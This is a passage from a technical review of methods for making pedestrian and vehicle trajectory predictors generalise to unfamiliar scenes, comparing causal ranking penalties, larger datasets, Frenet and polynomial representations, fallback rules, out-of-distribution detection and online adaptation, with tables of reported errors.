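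A smaller τ makes the penalty respond more sharply to differences in distance. With one non-causal neighbour and τ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 when the two distances are equal and 0.13 when the causal one is larger by 0.2. (The formula in the paper sums over agents with large effects, which contradicts the accompanying explanation and is presumably a misprint.)

This penalty pushes all causal neighbours away from the full scene, whether they shift the target's path slightly or a lot. The ranking penalty uses the size of the effects. For two neighbours with E_i < E_j, it is

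L_ranking = max(0, d_i − d_j + m)

where m is a small margin, set to 0.001. If the weaker neighbour has a distance of 0.05 and the stronger one 0.03, the penalty is 0.021. It falls to zero once the stronger neighbour's distance is larger by at least the margin.

Both penalties act on the encoder, and neither requires the forecast to change by the right amount. The rest of the network has to learn from the ordinary loss how to use the encoder's output. A more direct approach would be to train on the altered scenes with the new paths that the simulator produces for them. Rahimi and colleagues do not compare the penalties with this approach, so it is unknown how much they add over simply using the extra simulations.

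### Denser crowds and a narrow street

The training scenes show about 13 people in an open area. For the unfamiliar test scenes, Rahimi and colleagues raised the number to about 30, moved the crowd into a narrow street, or did both. In these scenes, AutoBot generally had lower errors when trained with the ranking penalty than with ordinary training or with augmentation (randomly dropping non-causal agents, as Roelofs and colleagues had done). Rahimi and colleagues report these results only in charts, as averages over five training runs.

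The team's code page, *Causally-Aware Representations of Multi-Agent Interactions* (socialcausality), gives results for D-LSTM. The ranking penalty reduced its causal error from 0.532 to 0.474 for direct causes and from 0.614 to 0.554 for indirect ones. Most of the error remained, even though the network had trained on the correct answers. FDE in unfamiliar scenes fell by 3 per cent in one comparison (from 0.717 to 0.697) and by 6 per cent in another (from 0.783 to 0.739).

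Some of the improvement may come from longer training. Rahimi and colleagues applied the penalties to AutoBot by training a finished model for ten more passes through the data. The causal errors of the unpenalised D-LSTM exactly match those in the earlier table, which suggests it received no extra training.

The tests also favour a causal method, because everyone in the new scenes still follows the collision-avoidance rule used in training. The number of people and the space around them change, but what the network learned about who reacts to whom is still correct. That may not be true in another city, where drivers might leave different gaps or give way in different situations.

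### From simulated to real pedestrians

Real recordings have no such labels, so Rahimi and colleagues trained on both kinds of data at once:

J = L_forecast(real scenes) + α · L_causal(simulated scenes)

The weight α was 1,000. The network learned to forecast from the ETH-UCY recordings and to estimate influence from the simulator data. The table gives ADE / FDE in metres, averaged over the five locations, for training with a quarter, half or all of the real data.

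| AutoBot training | 25% of real data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.539 / 1.113 | 0.525 / 1.085 | 0.517 / 1.090 |
| Simulated scenes mixed in | 0.542 / 1.128 | 0.523 / 1.111 | 0.507 / 1.075 |
| Same, dropping non-causal agents | 0.539 / 1.127 | 0.523 / 1.101 | 0.508 / 1.068 |
| Contrastive penalty | 0.532 / 1.096 | 0.520 / 1.074 | 0.509 / 1.069 |
| Ranking penalty | 0.516 / 1.063 | 0.499 / 1.029 | 0.494 / 1.018 |

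The ranking penalty reduced ADE by 4 to 5 per cent compared with using real data only, whatever the amount of real data. With half the recordings, it did better than every other method did with the full set. On the full set, its ADE was 1.4 centimetres, or 3 per cent, lower than with dropping non-causal agents. Rahimi and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the penalty's average advantage held.

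The size of each car's effect seems to matter more than whether the car is labelled causal or non-causal. When training used all the real data, the contrastive penalty was no better than mixing in simulated scenes without causal labels. This makes human labelling less useful, since people can mark which cars matter to a driver but can hardly estimate how many metres each one shifts the path.

Univ, the crowded square, is an exception among the five locations. With all the real data, the ranking penalty's ADE there was 0.539 metres, compared with 0.527 for mixing in simulated scenes and 0.518 for also dropping non-causal agents. Rahimi and colleagues suspect that the simulator resembles Univ closely enough that ordinary forecasting training on simulated scenes helps. But knowing who influences whom should be most useful in a crowd.

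ORCA is a poor model of these pedestrians. Used directly as a predictor, it has an ADE of 1.28 metres on ETH-UCY, compared with 0.51 for AutoBot. Rahimi and colleagues interpret the improvement despite this mismatch as a sign that causal knowledge carries over. The penalty could also be helping by reducing overfitting in general, though the weaker result with yes-or-no labels is some evidence against this. A better test would be to retrain with the effect sizes shuffled among the neighbours in each scene. If the labels are responsible for the improvement, shuffling them should remove it.

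Two further comparisons are less informative. On ETH-UCY, AutoBot scored 0.49 metres with the ranking penalty and 0.53 with an earlier causal-intervention method, but the earlier method's score is worse than that of AutoBot without either method. The ranking penalty was also tested with another predictor, Multi-Transmotion, on JRDB, a dataset for robots that move among people. In one indoor and one outdoor scene held out from training, it reduced the ADE from 0.379 to 0.342 metres, but only from 0.272 to 0.264 when the best of five paths was scored. The researchers do not report a version trained on the simulated scenes without the penalty.

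### Labels for vehicles

The labels are correct for ORCA's pedestrians, but some would be wrong for drivers. Under the 210-degree limit, someone directly behind the target cannot directly influence it, whereas a driver about to change lanes has to consider a fast car approaching from behind. The simulated crowds also have no traffic lights, so a network cannot learn from them to distinguish a car that makes the target brake from one that brakes for the same light.

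Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the visibility limit can produce unnatural movement, and suggest more advanced simulators such as *CausalCity* (2021). Vehicles in CausalCity avoid collisions and stop at traffic lights, and researchers can add confounders such as weather. Rahimi and colleagues leave testing their penalties with the Waymo and INTERACTION datasets to future work.

Lusvarghi and colleagues offer a partial counterpart for vehicles. They simulated 10,000 traffic scenes at one T-junction without traffic lights and had Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, plan a path through each. They started with an empty road, added one vehicle at a time and measured how far the plan moved. In one scene, a car turning across the route made Autoware slow down, which shifted its planned positions by 6.1 metres on average.

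They add vehicles to avoid the problem of the two cars that each block a left turn. But adding vehicles one at a time can miss influences that need more than one car. The table compares the two procedures, assuming that a blocked turn also sets the target back 6 metres and that the target in the queue has room to drive freely for five seconds if either car ahead is missing.

| Scene | Deleting either car | Adding either car to an empty road | Both cars together |
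|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction, where each car blocks the turn | 0 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Queue, where the slow first car holds up the middle one | 6 m | 0 m | 6 m |

Shapley values would give each car 3 metres in both scenes. The table assumes that the remaining cars react when one is removed. Lusvarghi and colleagues instead replay each vehicle's path from the full simulation, so the middle car would stay slow even with the first car removed. Their method would attribute all 6 metres to the middle car and none to the first.

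They used the labels to train a small model that estimates each vehicle's relevance. The model explained 79 per cent of the variation in held-out data and took 0.9 milliseconds per vehicle, compared with about 160 milliseconds to plan a new path in Autoware. The test scenes came from the same junction as the training scenes, and the model does not forecast motion, so the experiment provides no evidence about prediction in unfamiliar places.

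Its labels also describe Autoware, not a human driver. Lusvarghi and colleagues argue that measuring relevance this way is more accurate than asking people. In their example, a car that stops to give way does not affect Autoware's plan, although human labellers had marked such a car as important. But the researchers had given Autoware the car's actual path for the next ten seconds. A driver who does not know that the car will stop may well slow down, and a motion predictor has to forecast that reaction.

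Simulators learned from recorded traffic might give more realistic labels, but they can react badly to changes. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (*Beyond Simulation*, 2025) tested one on 4,393 Waymo scenes. They made the self-driving car follow its recorded path while the simulator controlled everyone else. In one scene the car stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. Realism fell noticeably in 17 per cent of scenes by the standard evaluation, and in 25 per cent when the evaluation also covered the agents people had marked as causal. A simulator that fails to make the following vehicle brake would wrongly label the car ahead as irrelevant to that vehicle.

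The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces this weakness to training on recordings in which nobody intervened. It suggests collecting data from self-driving cars that deliberately vary their behaviour to see how real people respond. Safety would, however, limit which changes a company could try on a public road.

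## Robustness without a causal regulariser

Simulators and human labels are expensive ways to teach a network what actually influences a driver. Developers can instead leave the training objective alone and change the data, how it is represented to the network, or what the car does when a scene looks unfamiliar. Much of the evidence for these alternatives comes from tests across whole datasets. Some of the experiments also control for data quantity or model size, which few of the causal papers do.

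### More scenes and more varied ones

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's data to one format, trained predictors on each dataset and tested them on all three. Their measure, Brier-minFDE, is minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave its best path. The table shows the results for MTR.

| Training data | Examples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
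|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Every model performed much worse on datasets it was not trained on. But a very large dataset from elsewhere can almost replace a small local one. On nuScenes, models trained on Waymo's larger dataset came within 8 per cent of those trained on nuScenes itself, and for Wayformer the difference was only 2 per cent.

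The bottom row shows where more varied training data helps, but it does not measure transfer, because that model was trained on all three datasets. On nuScenes, pooling the data cut the error on left turns from 4.85 to 2.82, but on straight paths only from 2.58 to 2.31. In the hardest scenes, where the true path departs furthest from a simple extrapolation, the error barely changed (4.25 to 4.20).

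To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot, a much smaller predictor, on 30,000 examples from each dataset. The last row shows their result for AutoBot trained on all of Waymo's data.

| AutoBot training | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 from nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| 30,000 from Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
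| 30,000 from Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| 1.8 million from Waymo | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |

Waymo's data still transferred best when the training sets were the same size. It has about twice the proportion of turns of the other two datasets and fewer scenes that are easy to predict by extrapolation. Training on sixty times as much Waymo data reduced the error by 0.69 on nuScenes and 0.81 on Argoverse 2, about as much as on Waymo itself (0.75), so more data also helps on unfamiliar datasets. But on both unfamiliar datasets, training on 30,000 examples from the dataset itself gave a lower error than training on 1.8 million from Waymo. A larger network might have made better use of the extra data.

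Datasets differ in recording method as well as location, so Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 10,000 examples from each of three cities in nuPlan.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

They attribute the poor transfer from Singapore to driving on the left. That cannot be the main difficulty everywhere, because the Boston model fell further behind the local model in Pittsburgh (by 1.7) than in Singapore (by 1.3). Transfer between Boston and Pittsburgh is also asymmetric, since the Pittsburgh model did quite well in Boston. Some cities evidently provide better training data than others, and a developer could find out which before collecting more.

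Extra data can address any kind of shift, provided that the new recordings contain it, but it requires more driving, labelling and computing. It can be combined with a causal regulariser, and an invariance penalty needs data from many cities to compare. But the regulariser may help less when there is more data. PCM's lead over Wayformer was only 3 per cent after training on Waymo's data, more data made MultiPath++ less sensitive to irrelevant neighbours, and on images, well-tuned ordinary training roughly matched the invariance penalties.

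### Waymo's scaling laws

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has far more data than any public dataset contains. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The models had between 0.9 and 118 million parameters and forecast eight road users together, eleven seconds ahead. For the best model at each computing budget C, the loss followed the curve

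L(C) = a · C^b + L_∞

where b is negative and L_∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. With ten times the computing, the best choice is a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many training examples. At a given budget, the best forecasting model is about fifty times smaller than the best language model, so a larger forecasting model can still run quickly in a car.

The gains carried over to simulated driving. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained the models to plan the self-driving car's own path and let them drive for 30 seconds at a time among recorded and simulated traffic. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or progressed much more or much less than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the original training used more computing power.

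*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also finds that larger motion models do better when they have enough data, but it trains and tests them only on Waymo's public dataset.

This is strong evidence that scale improves a predictor, but neither study reports results for a city left out of training. Baniodeh and colleagues drew on dense cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and they mention new areas only as a goal. In one of their experiments, models trained only on the other road users in Waymo's recordings could still forecast the company's own car, with ten miles of observed driving equivalent to two to three miles of demonstrated driving. If this holds more widely, a company could learn about a new city largely by watching its traffic. However, all the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so the two kinds of driving shared the same streets and sensors.

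A more direct test would be to withhold every recording from one city from training and plot the same curve for that city. If the error there fell as fast as it did elsewhere, there would be little reason to add a causal penalty. If the error levelled off much higher, more of the same data would not be enough.

### Does scale remove a spurious cue?

Supporters of causal methods reply that scale cannot remove a misleading cue that works throughout the data. In the earlier example of two cues, the neighbour's movement gives the wrong prediction in an average of 15 per cent of scenes across cities A and B, and the lane arrow does so in 25 per cent. A billion more scenes from A and B would only make those estimates more precise, and a model with ordinary training would still rely on the neighbour's movement.

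Data from city C, where the neighbour is wrong 90 per cent of the time, would change the choice. If a share c of the scenes comes from C, ordinary training prefers the arrow once

15 · (1 − c) + 90 · c > 25

which is true when c is above about 13 per cent. No penalty is necessary, only enough scenes in which the cue fails. A developer could even reach that share by repeating the scenes from C during training. A large network has a further option, which is to recognise each city from its map and use whichever cue works there. It would then do well in all three cities without having learned which cue to trust in a fourth.

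Scaling curves cannot show whether a model relies on spurious cues. A cue that works in both the training and the validation scenes lowers the loss on both, so the loss can fall smoothly even when the model relies heavily on that cue. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor in Waymo's curve comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplicity of the inputs, so the floor is not evidence of spurious cues either.

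The comparison of 30,000 local examples with 1.8 million from Waymo is more informative. It is consistent with the causal reply, since sixty times as much data did not make up for the lack of local scenes. But real differences in driving style, or in how each dataset represents its roads, would produce the same result, and a causal regulariser would not remove those differences.

The reply also counts against invariance penalties, which do not penalise a cue that works equally well in every training city. Developers need knowledge from outside the recordings to reject such a cue. They can supply it through human or simulated labels, or through their choice of the network's inputs.

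### Measuring positions along the lane

The path a manoeuvre traces on a map depends on the shape of the road. A car that follows its lane at 10 metres per second for three seconds ends up 30 metres ahead on a straight road. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, it ends up 28.2 metres ahead and 8.7 metres to the side. A network trained on few bends has to learn this geometry from those few examples.

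Frenet coordinates remove the difference by giving a car's position as its distance along the centreline of its lane, s, and its distance to one side of that line, d. Both cars then end at s = 30 and d = 0. Planners have long used these coordinates, and Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) applied them to prediction in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*. Their method picks the centreline that best matches the target's past track in position and shape, converts the track to Frenet coordinates, runs an existing predictor on it and converts the forecast back.

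To test it, they sorted the scenes of the first Argoverse dataset into ten groups by lane geometry, trained on seven and held out the other three. The table gives minADE in metres over six predicted paths, without and with Frenet coordinates.

| Model | Familiar geometry | Unfamiliar geometry |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.764 → 0.776 | 0.860 → 0.788 |
| WIMP | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.831 → 0.772 |
| LaneGCN | 0.715 → 0.722 | 0.765 → 0.733 |
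| Nearest neighbour with map | 0.634 → 0.828 | 1.969 → 0.998 |

The three neural networks' error fell by 4 to 8 per cent on unfamiliar roads and rose by about 1 per cent on familiar ones. One would expect this pattern from removing a misleading local cue, but CMVTP's results lacked it. The pattern is clearest for the nearest-neighbour method because it forecasts by looking up similar recorded scenes. Frenet coordinates halved its error on unfamiliar roads but reduced the benefit of memorising familiar ones.

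The test suits the method, since the researchers held out exactly the kind of variation that the coordinates remove. All the scenes come from one dataset, and Ye and colleagues left tests on Waymo's data and nuScenes to future work. The method also requires an accurate map and a sensible choice of lane. At a junction, the past track may match several centrelines equally well, and the chosen one gives little indication of where the driver will turn.

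Frenet coordinates in effect build in the causal assumption that drivers follow lanes whatever their shape. PCM is designed to learn something similar by replacing half of its map features with random values during training. For handling road geometry, the two approaches are alternatives, and Frenet coordinates are simpler and do not depend on a penalty weight. The two could also be combined, because changing the coordinates does not stop a model from relying on a neighbour that brakes for the same red light.

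### Roads and tracks as smooth curves

Datasets describe identical roads differently. Yao points out that Argoverse 2 stores a straight stretch of lane as its two endpoints, whereas Waymo's data has points all along it. A network trained on one format can learn to rely on the spacing of the points, which has nothing to do with driving.

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) replace the points with polynomials. Four control points define each piece of lane and six define each road user's five-second track. A straight lane of 30 metres, for example, can have control points at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres, however densely the dataset sampled it. Fitting a smooth curve to a track also discards much of the sensor noise, which Liu and colleagues had worried a network might use as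 a cue. The forecasts are polynomials too, so they cannot jump from one moment to the next.

Yao and colleagues trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on both Argoverse 2 and Waymo. They first gave the datasets the same length of history and removed map details that only one of them had. The table gives the average error in metres over 4.1 seconds, for the most probable path and for the best of six. "Target only" means the model learned only from the designated target vehicle in each scene.

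| Model | Parameters | One path, Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Best of six, Argoverse 2 → Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.989 → 1.744 | 0.423 → 0.718 |
| QCNet, target only | 7.6 million | 0.998 → 1.631 | 0.444 → 0.661 |
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.902 → 1.315 | 0.400 → 0.516 |
| Polynomials, target only | 0.3 million | 1.101 → 1.361 | 0.483 → 0.626 |
| Polynomials | 0.3 million | 1.161 → 1.139 | 0.491 → 0.530 |

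On Waymo's data, the polynomial model's most probable path was 13 per cent more accurate than QCNet's, although the model has less than a twentieth of the parameters. QCNet was slightly more accurate when each model was scored on the best of its six paths. On both measures, the polynomial model's error differs much less between datasets than QCNet's, partly because, as with CRiTIC, its error on familiar data is larger. The error of its most probable path was lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, which suggests that the Waymo scenes are somewhat easier over this horizon.

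A small network might transfer better simply because it cannot memorise as much. To check this, Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet and Forecast-MAE to about the size of the polynomial model, which remained more robust than either. Neither CaDeT nor PCM has a comparable control.

QCNet's best-of-six error on Waymo was 22 per cent lower when it learned from every road user in the scene, treating them all alike, than when it learned from the target alone (the "target only" rows). Switching from QCNet to the polynomial model, with both learning from the target alone, reduced the error by 5 per cent. Using the other road users' tracks required no more driving, because the recordings already contained them. Augmentation does not always help, however. When Yao and colleagues added mirror images of the scenes to a version of the polynomial model, its one-path error fell from 1.08 to 1.06 metres on Argoverse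 2 but rose from 1.32 to 1.35 on Waymo.

Polynomials mainly address changes in sensors and map formats. The experiment also changed the cities, so it does not show how much of the improvement is due to each. The method is somewhat less accurate on familiar data and might smooth away sudden movements, but the model ran in about 6 milliseconds, against QCNet's 121. Yao's dissertation extends the comparison to models trained on Waymo and again reports better transfer between datasets. Using the same inputs with a causal regulariser would make it clearer whether any further gain came from learning about drivers or from undoing quirks of the data.

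### Falling back on a simple rule

Even a well-trained network will still fail in some scenes. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* that MTR, tested on a dataset it had not trained on, did worse in many scenes than a rule that assumes constant velocity. Their system, APE, runs both and uses a second network, the router, to choose between them.

The router is trained while the network is still learning to predict. Early in training, the rule often gives the better forecast, and later the network usually does, so the router sees many examples of each. Li and colleagues argue that judging two finished forecasts is easier than producing one, so the router should transfer better than the network. They report that when APE was trained on either the Waymo or the Argoverse dataset and tested on the other, it was more accurate than the rule or the network alone, especially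 over long horizons.

A later comparison by Zong and colleagues seems to contradict this. On nuScenes, they measured a minADE of 3.66 metres for APE and 1.36 for plain MTR. They suggest that the router did not generalise to the unfamiliar roads, and that a constant-velocity rule is little use on bends. Another likely reason is that APE offered a single path while its rivals offered six. APE's minFDE and Brier-minFDE are identical in both of their experiments, which can happen only if its best path always had a probability of 1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether switching works.

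Switching requires an accurate router, because most scenes don't need the switch. Suppose the network is off by 1 metre in 90 per cent of scenes and by 6 metres in the rest, while the rule is always off by 3. The network alone averages 1.5 metres, and a perfect router would average 1.2. If the router chooses wrongly in a share e of each kind of scene, the average is 1.2 + 2.1e, so switching stops helping once the router is wrong in about one scene in seven.

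A fallback can help with any shift that makes the network fail badly, but it doesn't improve the network itself, and running a second large model takes extra time. It is easy to combine with a causal regulariser because the router uses only the finished forecasts. The fallback would be needed less often if the predictor failed less often.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

Instead of comparing forecasts, a detector can estimate whether the scene itself is unlike the training data. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, add one to a trained predictor without changing its forecasts. The true future is unknown while the car is driving, so they split the target's past in half and train an extra decoder to predict the second half from the first. The score is the size of the gradient

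S = ‖∂L/∂h‖

where L is the decoder's loss and h is the input to its last layer. A large gradient means that the network would have to change its internal features a lot to fit what the vehicle actually did.

The score was tested on the Shifts dataset, where some test scenes come from unseen cities (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) or include rain, sleet or snow. It was higher for a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene than for a randomly chosen familiar one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the best earlier method and 50 per cent for guessing. Using the loss instead of its gradient gave 51 per cent, so the improvement depends on the gradient. The calculation takes about 3 to 4 milliseconds.

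Seventy-one per cent is too low for deciding scene by scene when to use a fallback. In the example above, suppose the unfamiliar scenes are the ones in which the network fails, and the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width. With the best possible threshold, switching to the rule would then lower the average error by about two millimetres. Averaging the score over many scenes would make it far more reliable, but a company already knows when it has moved its cars to Tel Aviv. The score may be more useful for detecting unannounced changes, such as a faulty sensor or an unusual event on the road.

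The direction of the score is also unreliable. De Vita and colleagues removed all left turns, all right turns or all fast vehicles from Argoverse's training data, then tried to detect them. The success rates were 70 to 79 per cent, but the unfamiliar scenes often had *smaller* gradients than the familiar ones, and the results varied more between runs. They suspect that training on the reduced data had not converged. The method did much better in a driving simulator. One second before a crash at an intersection, it scored 96 per cent at distinguishing the run from a safe one, while the alternatives scored at most 68 per cent.

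Developers could use detection alongside a causal regulariser to find where the regularised predictor still meets scenes unlike its training data, and to choose which recordings to add next. Detection does not correct the predictor, so the two methods do not compete. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe such a cycle, in which a system trains on varied data, detects unfamiliar scenes on the road, falls back or adapts, and stores those scenes for the next round of training.

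### Adapting after arrival

Motion prediction is well suited to adaptation because, a few seconds after predicting a car's path, the system has seen where the car went and can use the error to update the network. Wang and colleagues recommend adaptation for shifts that last for a while, and fallbacks for isolated surprises.

Adaptation deals with real differences in driving style, the kind of change that an invariance penalty handles worst. Suppose drivers in a new city leave shorter gaps than drivers in the training data. If individual gaps vary by about half a second, observing 25 cars is enough to estimate the local average gap to within about a tenth of a second. Updating millions of parameters takes far more data, and a handful of unusual drivers could make the forecasts worse. A company would also have to check the safety of a predictor that keeps changing.

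Causal methods could help by limiting the update to one part of the network, which worked well for GCRL and MoSA. But adaptation also weakens the case for a causal regulariser. A coincidence that holds in one city is useful there, and a predictor that adapts to each city can use it instead of giving up accuracy for robustness. Relying on the coincidence becomes dangerous when it ends, for example when the city gives a lane its own traffic signal and neighbouring cars no longer brake together. There is a similar danger in a new city until the cars have observed enough traffic to adapt.
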